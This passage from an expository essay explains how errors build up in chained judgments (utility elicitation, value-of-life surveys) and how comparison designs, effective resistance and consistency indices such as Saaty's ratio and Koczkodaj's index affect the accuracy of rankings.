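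The 54 participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and having to choose between two operations. With disease 1, the common operation would give them 5 more years of life and the new one only 2. With disease 2, the common operation would give 6 years and the new one Y years. Participants stated the Y that would make the operations equally attractive. If someone answered 11, the next question replaced the 6 with 11 and asked for a new Y, and so on for four questions.

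Let p be the chance of disease 2, x₀ the starting value of 6 years, and x₁ the first answer. If the operations are equally attractive, the gain under disease 2 must balance the loss under disease 1:

p[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p)[u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand side is the same in every question, so every step up must add the same amount of utility. This holds even if the person misjudges p, as long as they do so in the same way each time. The average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grow from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so people valued additional years less when they already had more.

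Wakker and Deneffe excluded nine participants who gave incomplete answers or preferred less life to more, and blamed this partly on the complicated chained design. Chaining also led them to exclude another four, for whom no value of Y could make the operations equally attractive in the last question. These four had given the highest answers, so leaving them out biased the averages downwards.

But the direct alternative had its own bias. In other questions, 20 participants chose between a guaranteed lifespan and a gamble between the longest and shortest lifespans on their scale. Based on their trade-off answers, they should have required a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of the longest lifespan to match the three intermediate ones, but on average they demanded 54, 70 and 88 percent. Wakker and Deneffe attribute much of this to the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. The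 gambles used lifespans from each person's chain, so errors in the chain could have affected the comparison. Still, 14 of the 20 demanded too high a chance in all three questions and nobody demanded too low a chance in all three, which random errors would be unlikely to produce.

### Where error accumulates in the trade-off method

Errors in the trade-off method add up on the utility scale, so no logarithms are needed. If utility is measured in steps from the bottom, the variance after i steps is i times the variance of one step, as in any chain with independent errors. Researchers usually also set the utility of the last outcome to 1. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, shows that the variance for outcome i of n is then proportional to

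i(1 − i/n).

When both ends of the scale are fixed, the variance of the error is largest in the middle of the chain and zero at the ends. For a chain of four steps, the variances are 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0 times that of one step. If only the bottom is fixed, they are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times that of one step, which fits Wakker and Deneffe's conjecture that later outcomes would have larger errors. Fixing the top as well moves the accumulated error into the unit of measurement, so it still affects comparisons with anything outside the scale.

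Blavatskyy also looked for a procedure that accumulates less error. In the best one he considered for many outcomes, the researcher first finds a probability that the person treats as one half, then asks what sure amount is as good as a gamble between the top and bottom outcomes at that probability. This amount is the midpoint of the scale, and further questions divide each half in the same way. Reaching 64 outcomes takes a few rounds of halving, whereas the trade-off method would need a chain of 64 steps.

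Halving's advantage over the trade-off method depends on how many outcomes the researcher needs. Suppose every type of question is equally noisy and the person gives the probability in the trade-off questions a weight of one half. By Blavatskyy's formulas, the total squared error for 64 outcomes is then about an eighth as large with halving as with the trade-off method. For four outcomes, the trade-off method is slightly better. The experiments that Blavatskyy reviews used the trade-off method for at most six outcomes.

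This analysis assumes that errors average zero. *Asymmetric noise and systematic biases* (2020) shows that asymmetrically distributed answers to trade-off questions can systematically bias the estimated utility function. For example, people who are unsure might overshoot by more than they undershoot. If the average overshoot were half a year per question, the last of the four lifespans would be about two years too high, not counting any effect of earlier answers on later ones.

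### Chained gambles and the value of a life

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent an average of one death. The direct way to find this value is to ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, but people are bad at adjusting their answers to the size of the risk.

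Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children*, asked 99 students how much they would pay to remove a risk of losing £75. On average, the students would pay £6.21 to remove a 1 in 10 risk and £19.55 to remove a 5 in 10 risk, only about three times as much for five times the benefit. When the 1 in 10 risk was written as 100 in 1,000, they would pay £14.49 to remove it.

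Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, tried to make valuing a life manageable by dividing the task into steps. One question asks what a person would pay to avoid a certain illness, and another asks what risk of death they would accept to avoid it. Dividing the payment by the risk gives the value of a life. If someone would pay £5,000 or accept a 2 percent risk of death, the chained value is £250,000. Small errors in the stated risk can change the result greatly. If the person says 1 percent instead, the value doubles.

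Balmford and colleagues asked 300 parents in and around Cambridgeshire both chained and direct questions. To limit the influence of extreme answers, they also calculated averages without the top and bottom 5 percent. For the parents' own lives, these averages were £1.0 million and £1.3 million with chained questions, depending on the illness. With direct questions, they were £29,000 and £165,000, depending on the size of the risk. The chained values were therefore 6 to 45 times as high as the direct ones. For their children's lives, they were 27 to 41 times as high.

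This gap does not show which method is wrong, because the direct answers are a poor standard for judging the chain. Parents were willing to pay an average of £441 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and only £448 to reduce it by 5 in 1,000, and more than half would pay nothing.

A better test is to compare chains of different lengths. Balmford and colleagues did this in a second survey, of 996 parents across the UK. The illness was a recurring stomach complaint that would last either one year or for life. For the shorter chain, they divided what parents would pay to avoid the lifelong illness by the risk of death parents would accept to avoid it. For the longer chain, they divided what parents would pay to avoid the one-year illness by the acceptable risk of the lifelong illness, then divided the result by the same risk of death. If the parents' answers were consistent, both chains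 would give the same value of a life.

| Whose life | Median with one gamble | Median with two gambles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's own | £0.22 million | £3.69 million | 17-fold |
| Child's | £2.53 million | £519 million | 205-fold |

Noise does not explain these increases well, since unbiased errors should change the medians little. A 17-fold increase from adding one link corresponds to a bias of 2.8, compared with 0.1 in the earlier examples.

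The separate answers show where the chain becomes inconsistent. Parents were willing to pay a median of £3,600 to avoid the one-year illness themselves and £6,000 to avoid the lifelong version, or 1.7 times as much. But the median risk of lifelong illness they would accept to avoid the one-year version was only 7.5 percent, which implies that the lifelong illness is 13 times as bad.

Balmford and colleagues attribute the higher values to double counting. Parents who care more about their child's health than their own will both pay more to protect it and accept less risk to it, and the chain multiplies these two effects. Greater concern for the child cannot explain why the values for the parents' own lives also rose, so Balmford and colleagues conclude that the method double-counts the value adults place on their own health too.

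The certainty effect probably contributes, since each gamble offers a choice between having an illness for certain and risking something worse. People who dislike any gamble will accept too little risk, and the longer chain divides by two such answers. Income may matter as well. Savings limit what a parent can pay to avoid a lifelong illness, much as Saaty's scale limits a ratio to 9, but they don't limit the parent's answers about risk.

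Spread affects the means more visibly. Even without the top and bottom 5 percent, the mean value of a parent's own life was £1.7 billion with one gamble and £333 trillion with two. Some of this spread comes from real differences between parents, but some comes from the survey. Interviewers showed parents a shuffled set of cards with amounts from £60 to £6 million, and a first card ten times as high roughly doubled the amount a parent would finally pay. Because the order was random, this mostly added noise. But the computer program started every gamble at a risk of 50 percent, so any pull towards the starting point would have been a bias shared by everyone.

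These problems affect policy. British figures for the human cost of road casualties are based on Carthy and colleagues' chained study, according to *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the transport research organisation TRL. TRL recommends running more chains of questions in parallel so that researchers can check their values against each other.

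## How extra comparisons reduce the error

Parallel chains let researchers check one value against another. Combining two chains between the same items also gives a better estimate than either chain alone, if their errors are independent. A reviewer who has only a chain from A to D can therefore improve the estimate by adding comparisons, though some help far more than others.

### Fitting one scale to all the judgments

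Least squares, which reconciled the reviewer's four judgments of projects A to D, works on any connected comparison graph. If y_ij is the log of the judged ratio of item i to item j, and x_i the log worth of item i on the fitted scale, it minimises

Σ (y_ij − (x_i − x_j))²,

summed over all the judgments. At the minimum, each item's log worth is the average of the values that its own comparisons imply. On the reviewer's fitted scale, A has a log worth of 1.965. The comparison with B implies 1.445 + 0.693 = 2.138 for A, and the comparison with D implies 0 + 1.792 = 1.792. Their average is 1.965.

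Writing out this condition for every item gives a set of linear equations, Lx = s, where s_i is the sum of the judged log ratios of item i to the items compared with it. L is a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal holds the number of comparisons that involve each item, and every other entry is minus the number of comparisons between two items. For the reviewer's loop it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
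|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The Laplacian depends on which pairs the reviewer compares, not on the answers. So before asking a set of questions, the reviewer can work out how precise the resulting estimates will be, in units of σ.

Large sets of items can also be ranked from a small share of the possible comparisons. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) describes a ranking of the 149 teams at the 2010 Chess Olympiad based on 810 matches, which covered 7 percent of the possible pairings.

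A spanning tree is a set of comparisons that connects all the items without forming a loop, so it determines exactly one scale. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (Bozóki and Tsyganok, 2017) shows that the least squares scale is the geometric mean of the scales from all the spanning trees. Dropping any one of the reviewer's four judgments leaves a spanning tree. Three of these trees contain the direct judgment and make A worth 6 times D, while the fourth makes it worth 12 times. The geometric mean of 6, 6, 6 and 12 is 7.14, as before.

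Because least squares averages over routes, it can contradict a direct judgment. In an example from Csató and Bozóki, a judge rates the first of six items twice as high as each of the others, but rates the second nine times as high as the last. The fitted scale ranks the second item above the first, even though the judge preferred the first when comparing the two directly. Such reversals are rare. The judge compared every item with only the best and the worst, and only 56 of the 134 million possible sets of answers lead to a reversal.

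The Gauss–Markov theorem justifies using least squares. If the errors are independent, average zero and have the same spread, no other unbiased linear method has a smaller variance. Osting, Brune and Osher (2012) use this result to choose which pairs to compare in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*.

### Comparisons as resistors

The variance of the estimated log gap between two items is σ² times the effective resistance between them. The effective resistance is the resistance between the two items across the whole network of comparisons, with each comparison treated as a one-ohm resistor.

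Resistances in series add, so a chain of n comparisons has a resistance of n and a variance of nσ². For two separate routes in parallel, the inverses add:

1/R = 1/R₁ + 1/R₂.

Combining two independent estimates reduces the error. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, and the inverse variance of the result is the sum of the two estimates' inverse variances.

The reviewer can compare A and D through a chain with a resistance of 3 and a direct judgment with a resistance of 1. Together they have a resistance of 3/4. With σ = 0.9, the combined estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.2, compared with 2.5 for the direct judgment and 4.8 for the chain. Sempere's rule of weighting the routes equally would give a variance of (3σ² + σ²)/4 = σ², the same as the direct judgment alone, so adding the chain would not reduce the error.

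Adding a direct comparison between two items in any network reduces the resistance between them from R to R/(1 + R). For the two ends of a nine-step chain, the resistance falls from 9 to 0.9, and the typical error falls from a factor of 15 to a factor of 2.3. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that no other single new comparison would improve the estimate for that pair as much. Other additions can also help, and under these assumptions none can make the estimate for any pair less precise.

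A pair that nobody has compared directly can even have a smaller variance than one direct judgment would give it. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) gives the resistances for eight items at the corners of a cube, with a comparison along each of the 12 edges. The resistance between neighbouring corners is 7/12. Opposite corners are three steps apart, but the resistance between them is only 5/6 because so many routes join them.

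The electrical engineer Ronald Foster proved in 1948 that the resistances of all the compared pairs add up to one less than the number of items. The cube has 8 items and 12 compared pairs, each with a resistance of 7/12, so the total is 7. The average variance of a compared pair therefore depends only on the number of items and comparisons. The arrangement of the comparisons affects the average variance only for pairs that nobody compared.

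### Designs for sixteen items

Suppose the reviewer has 16 projects. Comparing them in a line takes 15 judgments, and the estimated difference between the two ends has a variance of 15σ². One more judgment, between the ends, turns the line into a ring. The projects farthest apart are now eight steps from each other in both directions, and two parallel routes with a resistance of 8 each have a combined resistance of 4, so the worst variance falls from 15σ² to 4σ².

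The reviewer could instead choose one project as a reference and compare each of the others with it. This star-shaped design also takes 15 judgments, but no two projects are more than two steps apart, so the largest variance is 2σ².

Comparing all pairs takes 120 judgments. Any two projects are then connected by a direct comparison, with a resistance of 1, and by 14 routes that each pass through a different project and have a resistance of 2. The inverses of these resistances add up to 1 + 14/2 = 8, so the variance is σ²/8. Longer routes don't reduce it further, because the 14 other projects are all at the same voltage and no current flows between them.

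This design uses eight times as many judgments as the line or the star. In a fairer comparison, each design would use 120 judgments, so the reviewer would answer every question on the line and the star eight times.

| Design | Judgments | Worst variance | Typical error | Worst variance with 120 judgments | Typical error with 120 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 15 | 15σ² | 33 | 1.875σ² | 3.4 |
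| Ring | 16 | 4σ² | 6.0 | 0.53σ² | 1.9 |
| Neighbours up to four places away | 54 | 0.81σ² | 2.3 | 0.37σ² | 1.7 |
| Star | 15 | 2σ² | 3.6 | 0.25σ² | 1.6 |
| All pairs | 120 | 0.125σ² | 1.4 | 0.125σ² | 1.4 |

Each typical error is a factor for the worst-placed pair, with σ = 0.9. Compared with the all-pairs design at equal effort, the line has 15 times the variance and the star has only twice the variance. When Singh and colleagues averaged over all items, they also found that comparing every pair was best and that the star was nearly as good.

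The star design has practical drawbacks that the table doesn't show. The reviewer must compare the reference project with every other project, which is hard if the reference is far more valuable than the rest. Asking the same question eight times helps only if the answers are independent, and a reviewer who remembers the last answer will probably repeat it. The all-pairs design avoids this second problem because the reviewer answers each question only once.

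A compromise is to compare every project with both the best and the worst one, which takes 29 judgments for 16 projects and has a worst variance of σ². Repeating these comparisons to reach 120 judgments lowers the worst variance to 0.24σ², slightly less than the star's with the same number of judgments.

Even many comparisons can leave a large error if they are in the wrong places. Suppose the reviewer compares all pairs within two groups of eight projects, and joins the groups with one comparison. The 57 judgments leave a variance of 1.5σ² between most projects in different groups, which is not much lower than the star's variance with 15 judgments. The one judgment that joins the groups contributes σ² of this. Repeating it seven more times would reduce the total to 0.625σ², while repeating each of the other 56 seven more times would only reduce it to 1.06σ².

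The order of the questions matters if the judge might stop early. Csató and Bozóki describe sequences for up to six items, designed so that whenever the judge stops, the answers come from the best possible set of pairs, or close to it. An experiment with human participants supported the sequences. They would suit someone like Leech, whose wildest answers came near the end.

If the reviewer only wants to find the best project, comparisons involving the likely winners are the most useful. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek simulated a procedure that updates the ranking after every answer and then compares the current leader with the highest-ranked project it has not yet been compared with. With 15 projects and spreads of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, the procedure found the best project in 86, 75 and 65 percent of runs using 45 of the 105 possible comparisons. With all 105, the figures were 86, 76 and 68 percent.

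### How the error grows with the number of items

The differences between designs grow as the number of items increases. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) studies ordinal judgments under the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that judges compare each chosen pair k times, and it fits the log ratios of wins to losses by least squares. If k is large, the relative error in the estimated worths is at most proportional to √(R/k), where R is the largest effective resistance between any two items. The paper also proves a lower bound on the error of any possible method, which has the same form but uses the average resistance in place of R.

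The table shows how their upper bound grows with the number of items n when k and the range of worths are fixed. The middle column gives the best earlier guarantee they cite, which was for a different fitting method.

| Design | Earlier guarantee | Guarantee from resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Line or ring | n² | √n |
| Two dense groups joined by a long line | n^3.5 | √n |
| Two-dimensional grid | n | constant |
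| Three-dimensional grid | n^(2/3) | constant |
| Star | √n | constant |
| Two stars joined at their centres | n^1.5 | constant |
| Randomly chosen pairs | constant | constant |

These rates ignore logarithmic factors. The error bound for a line grows with the square root of its length, like the error of a single chain, while the bound for a star does not grow. Earlier bounds were much too high for sparse designs because they depended on a different property of the graph.

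*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) derives the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve with a given total number of judgments. For numerical judgments of differences, which include log ratios, this minimum total squared error across items is proportional to σ² times the average effective resistance times the number of items. Least squares already achieves this, so another method could reduce the line's worst-case error by a constant factor at most.

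If the number of items doubles, a star or an all-pairs design needs about twice as many judgments to keep the average error per item the same. A line or a ring needs about four times as many. Two dense groups joined by a single comparison also need about four times as many if the judge spreads the judgments evenly. Shah and colleagues also proved that some sparse designs, known as expanders, match the all-pairs design up to a constant factor. In an expander, each item is compared with only a fixed number of others, but short chains of comparisons connect all the items.

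The theory predicted the results fairly well in experiments with real people. Shah and colleagues recruited 140 online workers for each of three tasks: judging the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Each worker answered questions from one of five designs, and the researchers combined the answers of five workers at a time. In general, the all-pairs design gave the smallest errors and the line design gave the largest. The researchers caution that real judgments may not follow the model, so results can differ from its predictions.

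### When only nearby items can be compared

A star or an all-pairs design requires the judge to compare items that may be very far apart. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, studied what happens if only nearby items can be compared. The items stand in a row, and judges compare each one L times with every item up to r places away. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the squared error in the log gap between any two of the n items is at most about

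(n/r² + 1) / (rL),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Multiplying this out gives two terms. The first, 1/(rL), applies even to neighbours, because each item takes part in only about 2r different comparisons. The second, n/(r³L), is the error added by distance. It falls with the cube of r because crossing the row takes about n/r long steps instead of n short ones, and roughly r²/2 parallel comparisons span any point along the way.

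The two terms are equal when r = √n. Once r reaches that value, the gap between the two ends can be judged nearly as accurately as the gap between neighbours. In a row of 10,000 projects, this means comparing each project with the 100 on either side, which takes about a million comparisons, or 2 percent of all the pairs. The variance of the estimated gap between the two ends is then only a few times that for neighbours, compared with 9,999 times in a simple chain.

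The effect is already visible with 16 projects. If the reviewer compares each project with those up to four places away, the estimated difference between the first and last projects has a variance of 0.81σ², less than the σ² of a single direct comparison. For the pairs the reviewer compared directly, the variance averages 0.28σ².

Restricting comparisons to nearby items is even less of a disadvantage on a two-dimensional grid. Chen finds that the radius only has to reach about √(log n), which is about 3 for 10,000 items.

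For value judgments, "nearby" could mean similar in value, since people may find it easier to compare two modest grants than a modest grant and a scientific revolution. Chen's analysis suits this case because it limits only the difference in value between items that judges compare, so the whole row can span a huge range. But the proof for the usual way of fitting the model requires far more judgments per pair than Chen thinks necessary. Chen therefore gives a second method, which fits overlapping stretches of the row separately and then joins them. Chen proves that this method works with very few judgments per pair.

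### What the resistor picture assumes

These results assume that the errors are independent and average zero. Unequal spreads are easier to handle. A comparison with twice the usual spread acts like a four-ohm resistor, and the fit should give it a quarter of the usual weight.

Bias is more serious. Suppose the reviewer overstates every advantage by 10 percent, whatever its size, so the bias is b = 0.1. In a line of 16 projects, the bias between the best and worst adds up to 15b, which inflates the ratio between them by a factor of 4.5. Comparing all pairs reduces the bias to 1.875b, which inflates the ratio by a factor of 1.2, because shorter chains of comparisons now connect the two projects. This is still larger than the bias of a direct comparison, which is b.

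The same bias would make the estimates for Chen's row of 10,000 projects very wrong. With one judgment per pair and σ = 0.9, the large number of comparisons would typically keep the error from noise in the ratio between the ends to a factor of only 1.2. But if every comparison overstated the higher project by 10 percent, the bias would inflate that ratio by a factor of about three million.

Extra comparisons also can't correct errors that belong to the items, as in Moss's model. Suppose these errors have a spread of 0.3. With all pairs of 16 projects compared, noise alone would make an estimate wrong by a factor of 1.4, and the item errors would raise this to 1.7. More comparisons by the same reviewer could never bring it below 1.5. A second reviewer might help if they don't share the first one's mistakes.

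The variance formula also assumes that the reviewer chose the pairs in advance. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek point out that choosing each question based on earlier answers changes the distribution of the estimates. If a lucky error puts a project in the lead, for example, the later comparisons will be different. They therefore use a Bayesian calculation to decide when to stop asking, which allows for this effect but depends on the assumed size of the noise. Some comparisons also leave residuals, the disagreements that remain after fitting, which can show when these assumptions fail.

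### When a chain beats a direct comparison

If every comparison has the same spread, a direct comparison is always better than a chain. But judging a ratio of 1,000 is probably harder than judging a ratio of 10, so a chain of three comparisons with ratios of 10 might be more accurate than one direct comparison.

To compare the two fairly, suppose the reviewer can make m judgments in total. Let s(G) be the spread of a direct ratio judgment across a log gap of G. Averaging m direct judgments gives a variance of s(G)²/m. In a chain of k equal steps, each step gets m/k judgments, and the variances of the steps add up to

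k × s(G/k)² / (m/k) = k² s(G/k)² / m.

The chain is better only if s(G) is more than k times s(G/k), which means the spread must grow more than proportionally with the log gap. If the spread is 0.9 for a ratio of 10, it would have to exceed 2.7 for a ratio of 1,000 for three steps to be better. A single direct judgment would then typically be off by a factor of more than 15.

Perception experiments suggest that the spread does not grow this fast. When people judged how loud one sound was relative to another, the spread of their ratio judgments was about 0.1 for similar sounds and 0.3 for sounds 20 decibels apart, and did not keep rising beyond that. When the spread levels off like this, direct judgments are better. Value judgments might behave differently, since a wiki stub and the founding paper of information theory differ in more than size.

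A chain of comparisons could still be less biased than a direct one. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* suggests that people can easily double or halve a reference number, but may struggle with extreme factors. If the reference is 10, they would have to realise that 0.1 is proportionally as far below it as 1,000 is above it. A judge who avoids such numbers will understate large ratios. Smaller steps might avoid this bias, unless each step adds a bias of its own.

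The intermediate judgments may also be useful for other purposes. The calculation above counts only their use in estimating one gap, but a foundation that wants to value all its projects needs those comparisons anyway.

With ordinal judgments, chains have a much stronger case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, let ρ be the true ratio between two items. As Hendrickx and colleagues derive, if a judge compares them many times, the estimated log ratio has a variance of

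(ρ + 2 + 1/ρ) / number of judgments.

For large gaps, this grows almost in proportion to ρ, and so exponentially with the log gap, because the worse item hardly ever wins and only its wins show how large the gap is.

A log gap of 6 is a ratio of about 400. If we split this gap into k equal steps and divide N judgments equally among them, the variance of the estimated gap is k²(ρ + 2 + 1/ρ)/N, where ρ is now the ratio for one step.

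| Steps | Log gap per step | Chance that the worse item wins | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.25% | 405 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.7% | 89 |
| 3 | 2 | 12% | 86 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 18% | 107 |

Three steps give the smallest variance, and two are nearly as good. In general, the variance is smallest when each step has a log gap of about 2.4, which means the better item wins about 92 percent of the time. Smaller steps add links without making each link much more informative.

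With 300 judgments, a three-step chain would typically misestimate the ratio by a factor of 1.7. If the reviewer used all 300 on the direct comparison, the worse project would have a 48 percent chance of never winning, which would make the estimated ratio infinite. Shah and colleagues likewise show that the worst-case error for ordinal judgments is unbounded unless the range of worths is limited.

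The chain's advantage depends on having projects at roughly the right intervals and on the odds multiplying from step to step. It also disappears if the reviewer only wants to know which project is better. Across a log gap of 6, one direct answer is right 99.75 percent of the time, while one answer at each of three steps would put all three pairs in the right order only 68 percent of the time.

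## What consistency checks detect and what they miss

A reviewer who cannot look up the true values can still check whether the judgments agree with one another. But a single chain of comparisons always passes this check, because some scale fits its answers exactly, even if they were guesses. Koczkodaj and Szwarc (2013), in *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that n − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to scale n items, so inconsistency can arise only when there are additional comparisons.

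Each extra comparison closes a loop. In a connected comparison graph, the number of independent loops is

comparisons − items + 1.

The reviewer's four judgments of four projects form one loop. Comparing all six pairs would form four triangles but only three independent loops, because if three of the triangles are consistent, the fourth must be too. Leech's 36 answers about 15 documents gave him 22 independent chances to contradict himself.

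The star design, which compares every project with a single reference, has no loops either. If the reviewer answers each of its 15 questions eight times, the repeats create 105 loops, as many as comparing every pair of the 16 projects once. But each of these loops contains only two answers to the same question, so they show how much the reviewer wavers but not whether answers to different questions fit together.

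Checking loops in one part of a graph also doesn't detect errors in another part. If a reviewer compares every pair within each of two groups of eight projects, then joins the groups with one comparison, the graph has 42 independent loops, none of which includes the joining comparison. That comparison contributes most of the error between the groups, and the reviewer has no way to check it.

### Circular triads

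The classic check for ordinal judgments dates from 1940, when the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith counted circular triads, sets of three items in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If a judge compares all pairs of n items, and item i wins s_i comparisons, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The first term is the total number of triads. In every triad that isn't circular, exactly one item beats both of the others, so the second term counts these triads by counting each item's pairs of wins.

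The coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible, which is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Suppose the reviewer compares all pairs of five projects, which win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. A triad is not circular if one project beats the other two, which happens in 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of the ten triads, so two are circular. The maximum is five, so ζ is 0.6.

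This score is worse than it sounds. Tossing a coin for every answer makes a quarter of the triads circular on average, which gives an average ζ of 0.5 with five projects and 0.19 with 15. The check is also easy to pass by luck when there are few projects. Random answers produce no circular triads 75 percent of the time with three projects, 12 percent with five, and about once in 6,700 attempts with eight.

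Ties create more ways to be inconsistent. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and the judge calls every other pair equal. All four triads are then inconsistent. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) gives a maximum of two inconsistent triads for four items when ties are not allowed.

Triad counts ignore the size of the ratios, so they would miss the reviewer's original inconsistency, in which A was worth 12 times D by one route and 6 times D by the other. Numerical triad tests exist, but *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds that one such test has limited power to detect that judgments don't fit a scale, because it relies on small local discrepancies. A test that combined information from all the comparisons did much better.

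Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Rank?* why a good consistency score on a single run is not enough. A judge could pick a random order of the items for each run and answer every question according to it. Its answers would never contain a circular triad, but its ranking would change completely from one run to the next. They recommend measuring how stable the ranking is between runs as well as how consistent the answers are within each run.

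### Saaty's consistency ratio

The best-known check for ratio judgments belongs to the analytic hierarchy process. Saaty arranges the judged ratios in a square matrix and looks for a set of weights that the matrix multiplies by a single constant, λ. If the judgments are perfectly consistent, λ equals n, the number of items. Otherwise it is larger, and the consistency index is

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1).

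To decide whether an index is large, he filled matrices at random with numbers from his scale and averaged their indices. The consistency ratio is the judge's index divided by this average, the random index. He suggested the ratio should be "of the order of 0.1", and users of the method now commonly treat 0.1 as the maximum acceptable ratio.

With three items, the ratio depends only on how far the chain and the direct judgment disagree. If they differ by a factor f, then λ = 1 + f^(1/3) + f^(−1/3), so

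CI = (f^(1/3) + f^(−1/3) − 2)/2.

The usual random index for three items is 0.58, so an index of up to 0.058 passes, and f can be as large as 2.76. If the reviewer judges A to be worth 3 times B, and B 3 times C, the chain makes A worth 9 times C, but a direct judgment that A is worth 4 times C would still pass. Saaty's 1977 simulation used only 50 matrices of each size and gave a random index of 0.416, which would lower the limit on f to about 2.4.

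One triangle is a weak test of how noisy a judge is. A judge with a spread of 0.9, like most of Sempere's researchers, would pass this test about half the time, while a steadier judge with a spread of 0.3 would pass 95 percent of the time.

### One bad answer among many

A serious error can have less effect on the consistency index when there are more items. Koczkodaj and Szwarc consider a judge who rates six items as equal in every comparison except one, in which the first item is worth 6 times the last. The consistency index is 0.081. They prove that if the odd answer is x and there are n items, the index is at most x/n². An error of any size will therefore pass the check if there are enough items, and they conclude that the index is unsound.

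The criticism is based on comparing the index itself with 0.1, but it also applies to the consistency ratio. Dividing 0.081 by Saaty's random index for six items gives a ratio of 0.07. With seven items, the judge could answer 9, the most extreme value on Saaty's scale, and the ratio would still be only 0.08.

Koczkodaj's own index, introduced in 1993, is the highest score of any triangle. A triangle scores 1 − 1/f if its chain and direct judgment disagree by a factor f. The six-item example gets 0.83, and the index identifies the triangles that contain the odd answer.

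This measure has the opposite problem, since a larger set of items has more chances to produce a bad triangle. Sixteen projects have 560 triangles, and even the steady judge with a spread of 0.3 would typically have one that disagrees by a factor of about five, for a score of 0.8. With three projects, the same judge would typically score about 0.3.

In his original paper, Saaty offered the partial defence that a few large errors affect the weights less when the matrix is larger, so a tolerant index may be appropriate. In the six-item example, his method makes the first item worth about twice the last, so if the two are really equal, the wrong answer of 6 produces only about a twofold error. But if the 6 was the judge's one careful answer, the method has weakened the effect of the most reliable comparison.

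The dispute continued over which properties an index must have. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) replied that Saaty's index meets Koczkodaj and Szwarc's own requirements for three items if the condition that an index must stay below 1 is dropped. *Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) accepted that the original list of requirements was incomplete, but defended the counterexamples. Both points can be right, because the requirements apply to single triangles, while the counterexamples involve one index summarising many.

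A more recent approach is to calculate how often random judgments would pass a consistency check. Rutka and Smarzewski's *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) derives formulas for the chance that such judgments score below a given threshold on Koczkodaj's index. For three items and random ratios between 0 and 9, the formula gives a 32 percent chance of falling within a factor of 2.76 of perfect consistency, the limit that Saaty's threshold allows.

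One proposal is to set the threshold so that fewer than one panel member would be expected to pass if everyone answered at random. Under the same assumptions, a panel of three could allow a disagreement of up to a factor of 2.9, but a panel of ten only 1.4. This protects against people who answer carelessly, but not against an expert whose answers are coherent and wrong.

For larger sets, Rutka and Smarzewski check only some of the triangles. With seven items, they use 7 of the 35, chosen so that every comparison appears in exactly one triangle. This saves work and makes an exact formula possible. But seven items have 15 independent loops, and seven triangles can test only seven of them, so a judge could get a perfect score and still be inconsistent.

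### The spread of the residuals

Another measure of inconsistency is the sum of squared residuals from the least-squares fit, divided by the number of independent loops. If the errors are independent and have the same spread, this is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance σ². When the judge has compared every pair, it is the same as the geometric consistency index, one of several measures that Brunelli and Fedrizzi analyse in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2013).

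The reviewer's original loop has four residuals of 0.173, so the estimated spread is √(4 × 0.173²) = 0.35. An estimate from only one loop is very imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 11. Comparing all pairs of 16 projects gives 105 loops, and the estimate would then typically be within 7 percent of the true spread.

This measure also helps explain Saaty's threshold, a consistency ratio of 0.1. Twice his consistency index is approximately the average squared residual. Multiplying this by n/(n − 2) gives an estimate of σ², because the fitted scale absorbs some of the error. With a random index of 0.58 for three items and Saaty's own values for larger sets, a ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a spread of about 0.6 for 3 to 15 items. Judges can therefore pass even if their single answers are typically off by a factor of 1.8. The threshold becomes more reliable with more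 loops. A judge with a spread of 0.9 passes about half the time with three items, but only about 4 percent with seven.

| Judgments | Inconsistent triads | Consistency ratio | Koczkodaj's index | Estimated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2B, B = 2C, A = 2C | 0 of 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A = 2B, B = 2C, C = 2A | 1 of 1 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| Six items equal, except that the first is 6 times the last | 4 of 20 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

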